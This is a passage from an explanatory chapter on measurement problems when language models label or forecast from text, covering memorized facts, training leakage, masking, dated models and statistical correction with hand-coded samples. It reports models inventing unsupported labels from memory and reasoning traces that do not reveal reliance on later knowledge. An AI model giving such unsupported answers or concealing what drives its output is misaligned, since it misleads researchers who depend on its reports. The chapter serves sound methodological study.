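As before, T is what the document states and S is what people generally know about the person. Wikidata is a poor reference because it records S. A second model that recognises the same celebrities could add the same facts, and so could a human coder who follows them in the news. Even a coder who sticks to the text would rarely catch the problem in a random sample, since few documents would both name a famous person and omit the fact.

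Luna's answers are partly defensible, because the name is part of the text and most documents that mention Sheryl Crow do mean the singer. Readers also need background knowledge to work out that someone who fixes leaking pipes is a plumber. If the researcher wanted the occupation of the person named, "entertainment" would be a sensible label. But Luna would not measure that variable well either, because it left the occupation undetermined for most of the celebrities it could identify. The resulting column would mix labels based on the text with labels based on Luna's training data.

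The wording of the prompt can make this worse. When Wang and Song added a warning that annotators with low accuracy would be removed from the project, the effect on occupation rose from 17.0 to 25.7 percentage points. Offering a bonus for every specific answer raised it to 29.3 points. The demand for accuracy increased the number of true labels while reducing the number of valid ones, because over 97% of the unsupported labels were still true.

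Fame can also change a model's ratings even when it doesn't change its factual labels. Wang and Song asked the models to rate job applicants for a leadership role from notes that mentioned only hobbies. Gemini never supplied a remembered occupation, but a celebrity's name raised its average rating from 1.08 to about 1.36 out of 10. Luna's ratings rose by 0.22 points, though that result did not hold up after correction for multiple tests on a held-out set of names.

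### Testing for leaked data

Memory causes a related problem when researchers use a model to predict an outcome from a text. Ludwig and colleagues gave GPT-4o only the descriptions of 10,000 bills introduced in the US Congress between 1973 and 2016 and asked whether each bill had passed. It was right 91.2% of the time for the House and 92.5% for the Senate.

This accuracy is not high enough to need the explanation they give, which is that the training data contained the bills. Only 7.4% of the bills passed the House and 6.0% passed the Senate, so always answering "no" would have been 92.6% accurate for the House and 94.0% for the Senate. GPT-4o identified about 20% of the bills that passed the House and wrongly flagged 3% of those that failed, which is better than guessing but not remarkable.

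Their second test is much better evidence. They gave GPT-4o the first half of each bill description and asked for the rest, and it completed 344 of the 10,000 exactly. It also completed 60 of 10,000 financial headlines from 2019 word for word, including one that ended with an analyst's new price target of 62. GPT-4o may have guessed some of the bill descriptions, because they are full of stock phrases such as "and for other purposes". Running the same test on bills introduced after its training ended would show how many it can guess.

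Ludwig and colleagues point out that training on a text can improve a model's performance even if the model cannot recite it, so a test of exact completion can miss leakage. A model that completes a bill's description exactly may still not have learned whether the bill passed.

### The condition of no training leakage

Leakage matters because it makes performance on old texts a poor guide to performance on new ones. Suppose a model is right on 95% of the texts it learned from and 60% of new ones. If 40% of the texts in a test set were in its training data, the model will score 0.4 × 95% + 0.6 × 60% = 74%, but a user who applies it to next year's texts will get 60%.

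Ludwig and colleagues therefore require that there be "no training leakage". In the simplest case, this means no overlap between the model's training data and the researcher's evaluation data. Their exact condition is weaker:

E[ Σ D × (q(t | D = 1) / q(t) − 1) × loss ] = 0

The sum runs over all the texts relevant to the question. D is 1 if the researcher's sample includes a text and 0 if not, t records whether the text was in the training data, and the loss measures the model's error on it. The ratio compares the probability of t before and after we learn that the researcher picked the text. If the texts the researcher picks are more likely than others to have been in the training data, and the model does well on such texts, the average error in the sample is too low.

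The condition holds if every text in the sample appeared after the model was finished, because the texts were then clearly absent from training and the ratio is 1. It also holds for confidential documents that were never public and for a random sample from a fixed collection.

In the last case, a random sample of bills from 1973 to 2016 gives a fair estimate of GPT-4o's accuracy on bills from those years. But that accuracy includes the effect of whatever GPT-4o memorized about them, so it isn't an estimate of how well GPT-4o would predict the fate of future bills.

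### Why a past outcome cannot test forecasting

Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) argue in *The Memorization Problem* that if a model learned an outcome in training, you can't tell from its answer whether it used forecasting skill or recall. A wrong answer doesn't rule out memorization either, because the model may have learned the outcome and be imitating someone who didn't know it.

A model's memory can affect a label even when the text being labeled was not in its training data. A model that never saw a 2007 article about the housing market still learned about the 2008 crash, so it may label the article negative when readers at the time would have found it optimistic. Ludwig and colleagues cite a study that gave Llama 2 company calls from late 2019 and asked what risks the companies faced. More than a quarter of its answers mentioned Covid-19.

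Lopez-Lira and colleagues suggest asking whether an analyst's label would change if the analyst knew what happened next. If it would, as with sentiment, importance or risk, the model's labels for old texts are suspect. They consider extracting names and objective facts generally safe, but Wang and Song's results suggest that extraction is safe only if the text contains the fact or the model reliably answers "cannot determine" when it doesn't.

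### Removing names

Masking works very well when the name is the only clue. When Wang and Song replaced each name with a placeholder, Luna's unsupported labels disappeared. Gender labels also improved, reaching 100% accuracy for all three models on texts that indicated gender with a pronoun. Comparing the labels with and without names is a check that needs only one extra query per text.

Real documents contain many other clues. Lopez-Lira and colleagues masked the names, numbers, places and dates in transcripts of earnings calls. GPT-4o still identified the furniture company Ethan Allen from one masked transcript, along with the quarter and year. It named the company in every call from Apple, Meta and Microsoft, and in over 85% of calls from each of the seven largest technology companies they tested. These companies are among the most written about in the world, so the rates for obscure ones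 are probably lower.

Dehkordi, Parvini and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Fast, Trading Late*, ran a better-controlled test with newer models. They masked news about S&P 500 companies and asked each model to choose the right company from four in the same sector and of similar size. A guess based only on how much news each company usually gets would be right 28% of the time. The commercial models were right 62% to 74% of the time. If we assume that a model either recognises the company or guesses at the 28% rate, the commercial models recognised 47% to 64% of the companies. An open model called Laya was right 32% of the time, close to the rate for guessing.

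A model can recognise a company without remembering what its shares did. Restoring the names did not improve the predictions of the best commercial model, and Laya's predictions followed a similar pattern even though it recognised hardly any companies. Dehkordi and colleagues take this as a sign that recognition did not drive the results, but note that it is not a direct test of memory. Failure to recognise a company does not rule out memory either, because, as Lopez-Lira and colleagues point out, a model that cannot name the company may still use what it remembers about the industry or the economy at the time.

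Masking can work when the input is mostly market data. *From Knowing to Doing* (2026), a benchmark for trading programs, replaced stock symbols with aliases and dates with day numbers. Ten attempts to undo the masking recovered both the symbol and the date at most 1.5% of the time. But according to *CAME* (2026), a study of revenue forecasts, the scale of a company's revenue, its past growth, its currency and its fiscal dates may identify it even after its name is removed.

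Researchers also have to decide what to mask. Ludwig and colleagues could not tell what to remove from a bill's description, which mostly states the bill's subject. If researchers mask too much, a poor result could mean either that the model lacks skill or that the masked text lacks the necessary information.

### Using texts from after the training cut-off

A model cannot remember an event that happened after its training ended, so testing on later texts rules out this kind of leakage. The main difficulty is knowing when training ended. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that a model's knowledge may extend a few months past the cut-off its developer states, and recommends using the release date instead. Even the release date can fail for a commercial model that changes after release. Ludwig and colleagues cite evidence that identical prompts to GPT-4o gave different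 results from month to month without any announced update.

Texts written after the cut-off are also scarce at first. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) notes that the short period after the cut-off limits statistical power. For example, Lopez-Lira and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether US economic growth would exceed 2.5% in a given quarter. It was right about 98% of the time before its October 2023 cut-off and 40% of the time after, but the 40% can be based on only a handful of quarters.

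Researchers can be sure of the timing if they collect predictions before the answer exists. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) asks models for economic figures before the figures are officially released. Dehkordi and colleagues have registered a similar test on news from late October 2026 onwards. Among other things, it will check whether the commercial models lose more accuracy on this news than models that could not have seen the earlier outcomes. They had not yet run the test when they published in November.

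Such a test set goes out of date as soon as developers train a new model on text from the same period. This approach also can't help a historian who wants to label speeches from the 1990s, because all current models were trained after those speeches were given.

### Models with dated training data

The historian could instead use a model whose training data stops at a known date. *DatedGPT* (2026) describes twelve such models, one for each year from 2013 to 2024. The researchers trained each from scratch on about 100 billion tokens (words or parts of words) from before its cut-off, and also dated the examples that taught it to follow instructions. They tested how well each model predicted text from different years and found that its knowledge stopped at its cut-off.

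Comparing models with different cut-offs also measures the effect of leakage. On more than 61,000 sets of company headlines, models whose training covered the outcome period had an advantage of 26.4 basis points (about a quarter of a percentage point) of return for each standard deviation of their signal. The leak-free models still predicted returns, so memory doesn't explain all of the apparent skill.

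The disadvantage is lower quality. Each model has 1.3 billion parameters, far fewer than a leading commercial model, and is competitive only with open models of similar size. A researcher would avoid leakage but accept more ordinary labelling errors, and would need to check whether that was worthwhile. For recent texts, Ludwig and colleagues suggest the cheaper option of taking an open model with a fixed publication date and using only documents that appeared afterwards.

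### Telling the model to ignore what it knows

Telling the model to use only information from before a certain date is the easiest remedy, but there is good evidence that it doesn't work for forecasting. When Ludwig and colleagues added such an instruction, GPT-4o still completed 330 bills exactly, compared with 344 without it. For headlines the number rose from 60 to 73, which could easily be chance. Lopez-Lira and colleagues told GPT-4o to ignore everything after 2010 when predicting economic growth. Its accuracy was 97.6% before that date and 98.0% after it.

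Success depends a lot on how directly the question asks about the knowledge the model was told not to use. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) tested three models on three kinds of question.

| What the model should ignore | Example | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| A fact the question asks for | Who is the US president? | 82.5% |
| A newer meaning of a word | What does "TikTok" mean in 2010? | 70.0% |
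| An event that changed the answer | From 2018, when will the Tokyo Olympics be? | 19.2% |

The right answer in the last example is 2020, because nobody in 2018 knew that a pandemic would delay the games. The instruction usually failed on this kind of question, which is the closest to forecasting.

Better wording helps to some extent. Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, had models restate their cut-off date and then recall a relevant fact from before it. On questions like the Olympics one, this raised GPT-4o's share of correct answers from 50.5% to 66.4%. The absolute rates are hard to interpret because the same plain instruction changed GPT-4o's answer on 14% of these questions in the first study and 57% in the second, which used a narrower selection of questions and a different answer format.

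These tests also check only whether the model changes its answer, which it can do while its knowledge still affects its forecasts. Li, Wang and colleagues measured the forecasts themselves in *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026). They gave nine models more than 400 questions from forecasting tournaments and told them to use only knowledge from before 2023. Some of the events happened before every model's cut-off and the others after every cut-off, so the two groups would have been about equally hard if the instruction had worked. It closed 48% of the gap in difficulty. For business questions it closed 91%, but for politics and geopolitics only 33%, perhaps because people write so much about elections and wars.

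A comparison of two models suggests that the later questions were not simply harder. Events from the last quarter of 2024 came after GPT-5.1's cut-off and mostly or entirely before DeepSeek-V3.2's. On questions about these events, DeepSeek's average squared error was 0.136 and GPT-5.1's was 0.204. Always answering 50% would give 0.25. On questions that neither model could have seen, DeepSeek did slightly worse than GPT-5.1 (0.23 against 0.21).

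Reading a model's reasoning does not reveal the problem. Models trained to reason at length had larger gaps than the others, but 98.8% of their written reasoning did not mention later events. Reasoning models had done much better than others on the Olympics type of question, so they may be good at giving the answer that fits the date without being better at forecasting as if they didn't know the outcome.

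By contrast, when Wang and Song told Luna that the person in the text might share a name with a celebrity but was not that celebrity, its unsupported labels for occupation, age and country fell to zero. However, its accuracy on gender also fell, from 86% to 78%, even where a pronoun gave the answer. Luna's task was probably easier than forecasting because the model can check whether a text contains an occupation. A forecasting model has no separate record of what people knew in 2022 to check its answer against.

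## Coding political and social text, and correcting the labels with a human-coded sample

Political scientists usually code texts to compare groups. They might ask whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones, or whether male and female authors write about different issues. If an LLM does the coding, its mistakes can change the answer even when most of its labels are right, because the comparison depends on how the mistakes are spread between the groups.

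### How often LLM labels change a study's conclusion

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often this happens. They collected 37 coding tasks from 21 datasets that people had already coded for things like topic, political ideology and hate speech. They had 18 models code the same texts, with five to seven prompts per task, producing 13 million labels. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and models from the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families.

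The researchers wrote 2,361 hypotheses about differences between two groups of texts. They tested each one with the human codes and again with the LLM labels, and treated the human-coded result as correct. The LLM labels could produce a statistically significant difference where the human codes showed none, miss one that the human codes showed, or reverse its direction.

| Labeller | False differences | Missed differences | Reversed differences | Combined risk |
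|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 32% | 4% | 31% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 26% | 32% | 5% | 32% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29% | 37% | 7% | 37% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 26% | 59% | 16% | 50% |
| Random labels | 8% | 93% | 4% | 53% |

The first column of percentages covers hypotheses with no significant difference in the human codes, and the next two cover hypotheses with one. The combined risk is half the sum of the three percentages. The widely quoted 31% is an average that gives equal weight to both kinds of hypothesis, but the share of wrong conclusions in a real field would depend on how many of its hypotheses are true. The smallest models' combined risk was barely better than that of random labels.

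The figures may also overstate how much the results changed. If the human codes give a p-value of 0.06 and the LLM labels give 0.04, that counts as a false difference, even though the two estimates may be nearly the same. The rate of false differences approached 70% where the human codes gave a p-value just above 0.05, but errors were common far from that threshold too. Even when GPT-4o's labels correctly showed a difference, the estimated size was off by about 40% on average.

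Label accuracy was a poor guide to which conclusions would be wrong. A regression on accuracy, task, model, prompt and closeness to the significance threshold explained only 15% of the variation in errors, and accuracy accounted for less than a tenth of that. How detailed the prompt was and whether it included examples accounted for almost none. Low accuracy did matter, with the risk of a wrong conclusion typically above 40%. But in one task, some labels were 93% accurate and still gave wrong conclusions half the time. The accuracy score gives more weight to common categories, so a labeller can score well while misjudging a rare category that the hypothesis is about.

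A researcher who wanted a statistically significant result could get one for 94% of the hypotheses with no real difference by choosing a particular combination of model and prompt. Restricting the choice to the seven best models lowered this only to 70%.

### Newer models

All of these models are now old, and nobody seems to have repeated the study on 2026 models. The risk fell as models became more capable, so it is probably lower today, but the gains were already shrinking. Going from 8 billion to 70 billion parameters lowered Llama's risk by only five percentage points.

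In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) ran a smaller test on 20 models, from GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.8. They gave the models 100 pairs of food diaries, each pair covering two consecutive days, and asked which day had fewer calories. The second day was lower in about half of the pairs, so an unbiased labeller would choose it about half the time. They tried 11 combinations of prompt and settings, including some with biasing instructions. Only 2 of the 184 usable results reached 59%, roughly the threshold for statistical significance with 100 pairs.

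This is reassuring, but the researchers made the test easier by shuffling the order of the two days, which left the models little information that could bias their mistakes towards the second day. Labour and Conservative manifestos, by contrast, differ in vocabulary, style and subject, and any of these differences could make a labeller's mistakes more common in one party's texts.

The second task showed that a trivial choice, such as how many texts the model sees at once, can still change the labels. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read 100 peer reviews from 2020, almost certainly written by people, and judged whether AI had written each one. It labeled none of them as AI when it saw them one at a time, but labeled 11 to 13 of the 100 as AI when it saw them in batches of ten.

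Thomas and colleagues propose that researchers publish their full procedure in advance and run it on the first suitable model released afterwards, so that they can't choose convenient settings. About 73% of the false effects in each task disappeared on the next model. In the diary task, a result counted as a false effect if it reached 53%. About 76% of all the diary results fell below that threshold, so most of these effects were probably noise. The proposal should work well against deliberate selection, but it can't remove a bias that the next model shares.

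Other recent work suggests that the choice of model still matters a great deal. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (Timoneda and Vallejo Vera, 2026) shows with three datasets that changing how texts are labelled can reverse the sign of a regression result. In *Estimating the Geopolitical Preferences of Large Language Models* (2026), replacing one model with another changed measured support in United Nations votes by almost 60 percentage points. That study measured the models' own positions rather than their coding, but it warns that those positions could affect coded data.

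### How a 90%-accurate labeller creates a false difference

Suppose a researcher has 5,000 speeches by opposition politicians and 5,000 by members of the government, and wants to know which group attacks its opponents more often. The true rate is the same, with an attack in 30% of each group's speeches. An LLM labels every speech and gets 90% of the labels right in both groups. But it often mistakes the opposition's heated language for an attack, because opposition politicians talk that way about everything, and it often misses attacks by members of the government because they are polite.

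| | Opposition | Government |
|---|---|---|
| Speeches with an attack | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| False alarms | 450 | 50 |
| Missed attacks | 50 | 450 |
| Speeches labelled as attacks | 1,900 (38%) | 1,100 (22%) |

The labels show a difference of 16 percentage points, about 18 standard errors from zero, where none exists. Labelling more speeches would make this false difference look more certain. Checking accuracy separately for each group wouldn't reveal the problem, since accuracy is 90% in both. A second model that also confuses heated language with an attack would appear to confirm the result.

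The harm comes entirely from the direction of the errors. If each group had 250 false alarms and 250 missed attacks, the labeller would be just as accurate, and the estimated rate would be 30% in both groups.

### Estimating the bias and removing it

A fairly small set of hand-coded speeches is enough to correct this. Ludwig and colleagues describe the method for a regression in which the label is the outcome:

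1. Label all the texts with the LLM and estimate the relationship of interest, here the difference between the groups.
2. Hand-code a random sample of the texts.
3. For each text in the sample, subtract the human code from the LLM label to get the error, and estimate how the error varies with the explanatory variable, here the group.
4. Subtract the result of step 3 from the result of step 1.

In symbols, if β̂ is the estimate from the labels and λ̂ is the estimate from a regression of the errors on the same explanatory variable, then

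corrected estimate = β̂ − λ̂

(The published equation has a plus sign, but the accompanying text says to subtract, which is right when the error is the label minus the code.)

Suppose the researcher hand-codes 200 speeches from each group, and the errors occur at their usual rates. The opposition speeches have 18 false alarms and 2 missed attacks, so the labels overstate the share of attacks by (18 − 2) / 200 = 8 percentage points. The government speeches have 2 false alarms and 18 missed attacks, so the labels understate the share by 8 points. The errors therefore create a 16-point difference between the groups, and subtracting this from the 16-point difference in the labels leaves a corrected difference of 0.

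A real sample wouldn't match so neatly, and the corrected estimate would vary depending on which speeches were sampled. The table compares three ways of studying the 10,000 speeches, assuming the human codes are right.

| Method | 95% margin of error | Chance of missing a true 5-point difference |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-code all 10,000 | ±1.8 points | Under 1% |
| Hand-code 400 and ignore the LLM | ±9.0 points | 81% |
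| Label all 10,000 and correct with 400 hand codes | ±6.3 points | 65% |

The corrected estimate is about as precise as one from 825 hand-coded speeches, so adding the LLM's 10,000 labels roughly doubles the effective size of the 400-speech hand-coded sample. The estimate is still much less precise than one from 10,000 correct labels would be.

Ludwig and colleagues tested the method on descriptions of bills in the US Congress, which trained people had already sorted by policy topic. They labeled the bills with GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano. They then repeatedly drew 5,000 bills, revealed the human codes for 250 of them, and estimated how a bill's topic related to facts such as its sponsor's party. Most uncorrected estimates were substantially biased, but the corrected ones were close to unbiased for every model and prompt. The corrected estimates' 95% confidence intervals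 contained the right answer about 95% of the time. In every case, the corrected estimates were also more accurate on average than estimates from the 250 human codes alone.

The correction also makes it harder to get a desired result by trying many prompts. A bad prompt produces a larger estimated bias, which the researcher subtracts, so every prompt leads to an estimate of the same quantity. Some prompts give more precise estimates than others, and a researcher could still try several and report the most convenient estimate, but the range of estimates is much narrower.

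The subtraction above doesn't work if the label is the explanatory variable, as when researchers use the tone of a headline to predict a share price. Errors in the label also tend to shrink the estimated relationship in this case, and researchers need a different formula, which uses the same kind of hand-coded sample.

### Prediction-powered inference and design-based supervised learning

Two well-known methods use the same idea. In prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues published in 2023, researchers calculate an estimate from the model's labels for all the texts, then adjust it by the error estimated from the hand-coded texts. For a difference between two groups, this amounts to the calculation above.

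Design-based supervised learning, from Egami and colleagues, corrects the value for each text before the regression. In its simplest form, a text that nobody hand-coded keeps its label, and a hand-coded text gets

corrected value = label + (code − label) / π

where π is the probability of choosing that text for hand-coding. In the example π is 200 / 5,000 = 0.04, so each hand-coded speech represents 25 speeches. A false alarm gets a value of 1 − 25 = −24, and a missed attack gets 0 + 25 = 25. These values make no sense for a single speech, but they add up correctly. The opposition's total is 1,900 − (18 × 25) + (2 × 25) = 1,500, which is the true number of attacks.

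Dividing by π, each text's probability of selection, lets researchers hand-code a larger share of the difficult texts without distorting the result. They have to choose the texts at random with known probabilities, and every text needs some chance of selection. Baumann and colleagues explain that the method then remains valid however biased the labels are. Researchers who pick out the interesting texts by eye can't use the method because they don't know π.

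### The cost in missed effects

Baumann and colleagues compared 21 ways of using human codes, including design-based supervised learning. When they used LLM labels alone, or replaced some of the labels with human codes, they found a false difference for 30% to 38% of the true null hypotheses. When they used only 100 human codes, they found one for about 10%.

They present this as 100 human codes outperforming 100,000 LLM labels. The human codes did produce fewer false differences, but that is weak evidence of their relative quality. Random labels produced fewer still, at 8%, because tests using them rarely find any difference at all. A more persuasive result is that 1,000 human codes alone had a combined risk of about 20%, compared with 31% for the best model's labels.

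The corrections reduced false differences to about the level found with human codes alone, but they raised the rate of missed or reversed differences by up to 60 percentage points compared with simply mixing human codes and model labels. This is roughly what one would expect from the speech example. Uncorrected labels appear very precise, so analyses that use them find many real differences along with many false ones. The correction accounts for uncertainty about the labeller's errors, which is large when the hand-coded sample is small.

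The two studies disagree about whether LLM labels are worth using once researchers have human codes. Ludwig and colleagues found that adding corrected labels always helped, while Baumann and colleagues found that 1,000 human codes alone did better on average than the corrections. Task difficulty may explain much of the disagreement. A bill's topic is usually obvious from its description, but some of the 37 tasks had accuracy scores near 20%. In the speech example, the simple correction does worse than the 400 hand codes alone once the labeller gets more than about 20% of speeches wrong, because the labeller's errors then vary more than the codes themselves. The studies also measured different things, and an estimate can be closer to the truth on average but still fall on the wrong side of a significance threshold.

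Timoneda and Vallejo Vera report that an ensemble of open models recovers much of the precision lost by correcting the labels. This works only if the models make mistakes on different texts. According to the chapter, one reason they may not is that their training text overlaps.

### When the human codes are wrong

The correction can recover only the answer that hand-coding would have given. If the human coders also mistook heated language for attacks, and made half of the LLM's uneven errors, the corrected estimate would still show a false difference of 8 points, down from 16. Baumann and colleagues used the human codes as the answer key in their comparison, so the hand-coded samples were correct by definition. They had also removed texts on which the coders disagreed.

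Human codes contain mistakes too. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera cite an audit of ten popular machine-learning datasets that found errors in at least 3.3% of the labels on average. Some codes attributed to people may also come from an LLM. Veselovsky and colleagues estimated in 2023 that 33% to 46% of crowd workers used an LLM for a task that involved writing text. Coding is a different task, so the share may differ, but if crowd workers use LLMs for it too, researchers may be checking one LLM's labels against another's.

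In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) argue that human codes should not automatically take priority over model labels. They took one yes-or-no coding task from each of 14 published political science studies, with 100 texts per task. The three researchers, all PhD students, each coded every text independently. Thirteen models, ranging from Mistral 7B to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, also coded every text independently, using the same written instructions.

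On the seven tasks where people agreed most, their average agreement was 0.61 by Krippendorff's alpha, and the agreement of every model except Mistral with people ranged from 0.47 to 0.64. On the other seven tasks, agreement between people was only 0.28, and the same models' agreement with people ranged from 0.29 to 0.44. People and models also had trouble with the same texts. On the first set of tasks, the models matched a human coder on about 89% of texts when the other two coders agreed, but on only 66% when they didn't.

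Much of the disagreement came from vague instructions. For one task, deciding whether a text discusses an adversary's domestic politics, the researchers wrote clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases. Agreement between people rose from 0.27 to 0.64, and most of the newer models improved too. Two small models did worse with the longer instructions.

The human standard in this study was not very high, because the coders had no training or practice. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that trained coders would probably agree with one another more often. GPT-5.5 also helped write the instructions, which may have made them easier for LLMs to follow, although the main findings held with the original instructions from three other papers. The study gives good evidence that current models agree with lightly prepared human coders about as often as those coders agree with one another.

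An LLM can agree with human coders as often as they agree with each other and still give a different result in a comparison between groups. Suppose two people code the speeches in the earlier example, and each gets a random 10% wrong. They will agree with each other on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of speeches, and each will agree with the LLM on 82% too. But the people's random errors affect both groups equally, so their codes show no difference between government and opposition, while the LLM's labels show a difference of 16 points.

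Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, report a real case in which similar agreement rates hid a systematic disagreement. Llama 3.3 labelled whether chatbots maintained, softened, dropped or replaced their claims when users challenged them. Its kappa with a human coder was 0.52, close to the 0.54 between two human coders. Yet when both people agreed on one of the four labels, Llama chose that label only 45% of the time. The figure rose to 85% for the simpler distinction between broadly keeping a claim and giving it up.

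Nakamura and colleagues recommend using disagreement between models to find ambiguous texts for people to review. This is a sensible way to direct limited human effort, but by my calculation from their figures, two randomly chosen models gave the same label about 73% of the time on texts that had split the human coders. A researcher who looks only at the models' disagreements will miss ambiguous texts that the models all label the same way.

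For texts that remain ambiguous, they propose reporting a range. Suppose 100 of 1,000 speeches are ambiguous, and 270 of the other 900 are labelled as attacks. If none of the ambiguous speeches is an attack, the share is 27%, and if all of them are, it is 37%. The range shows uncertainty that forcing every speech into a category would hide, but it quickly becomes uninformative. If government and opposition both have a range of 27% to 37%, the difference between them could be anywhere from −10 to +10 percentage points. The basic method also assumes that the labels on unambiguous texts are right.

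### Validating a label without a reference

*Validating Large Language Model Annotations* (Hansen, 2026), a Federal Reserve working paper, proposes a check that needs no human codes. A good label should help reconstruct the text it describes. If a model labels a passage "negative", the researcher asks a model to write many negative passages of the same length, style and subject, and measures how similar they are to the original. The label passes if the original is about as similar to the new passages as they are to one another.

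Two further tests are meant to keep a model from confirming its own mistakes. In the first, the model labels the passages it has just written, and at least 90% must receive the label they were written for. In the second, passages written for different labels must be clearly distinguishable.

The tests catch some poor labels. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrongly found a discussion of investments in a passage from a bank's annual report, and the label failed. When Hansen offered a five-level scale of sentiment, the model labelled a news item "mostly negative", but then gave that label to only 7% of the "mostly negative" passages it wrote. This suggests that the model did not consistently distinguish "negative" from "mostly negative". The method also rejected some labels that looked right, such as one that gave technological developments as a topic of an earnings call.

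Hansen then applied the method to sentences from financial news that people had labelled as positive, neutral or negative for investors. Where the human coders had all agreed, 82% of Claude's labels passed, and 92% matched the human label. Where the coders had often disagreed, 68% passed and 65% matched.

Some of the labels that passed contradicted the human coders, who had called those sentences neutral. Hansen suggests that the model's labels reflected implications for share prices that the coders missed. That is possible, but the test can't show which labels were right. Comparing both sets of labels with later share price movements would be a better test, because the coders had to judge whether the news might affect the company's share price.

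Hansen acknowledges that one kind of error can pass every test. If a model swaps positive and negative both when it labels texts and when it writes them, the mistakes cancel out. If it errs in only one direction, writing positive texts whichever label it is given, the passages for different labels look alike and the tests detect the problem. She considers a complete swap very unlikely because the mistakes would have to be systematic and match exactly. She is probably right for a word as familiar as "negative", but the risk seems much greater for a less familiar concept, because a single misunderstanding would affect both labeling and writing. Hansen herself points out that an LLM uses the same network and learned representations for both. A model that equates political attacks with heated language would label heated speeches as attacks and write heated speeches when asked for attacks. The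 new speeches would resemble the originals, so the wrong labels could pass.

### Errors that people and models share

Neither approach can reliably detect an error that people and models share. In Nakamura and colleagues' study, a text that everyone misreads in the same way counts as unambiguous. Hansen's method doesn't depend on people, so it could support a correct label that every human coder rejected. But it compares the model's labels only with the model's own writing, and an error the model learned from people would affect both.

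Detecting a shared error requires evidence from outside the text, just as a biopsy can show that a whole panel of radiologists was wrong. Such evidence exists for some political and social measures. The peer reviews from 2020 are dated, the food diaries have recorded calories, and a politician's party is on record. A researcher measuring ideology from speeches could check whether the scores predict how the speakers vote.

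For other measures, it isn't clear what the evidence would be. Nakamura and colleagues' three coders agreed on whether speeches used emotive rhetoric slightly less often than chance would predict. Better instructions might fix that, or many speeches may have no definite answer. Ludwig and colleagues consider defining such a concept as whatever a particular model outputs for a particular prompt. The labels would then be correct by definition, but the definition would change with every new model, and researchers would no longer be studying the concept they started with.
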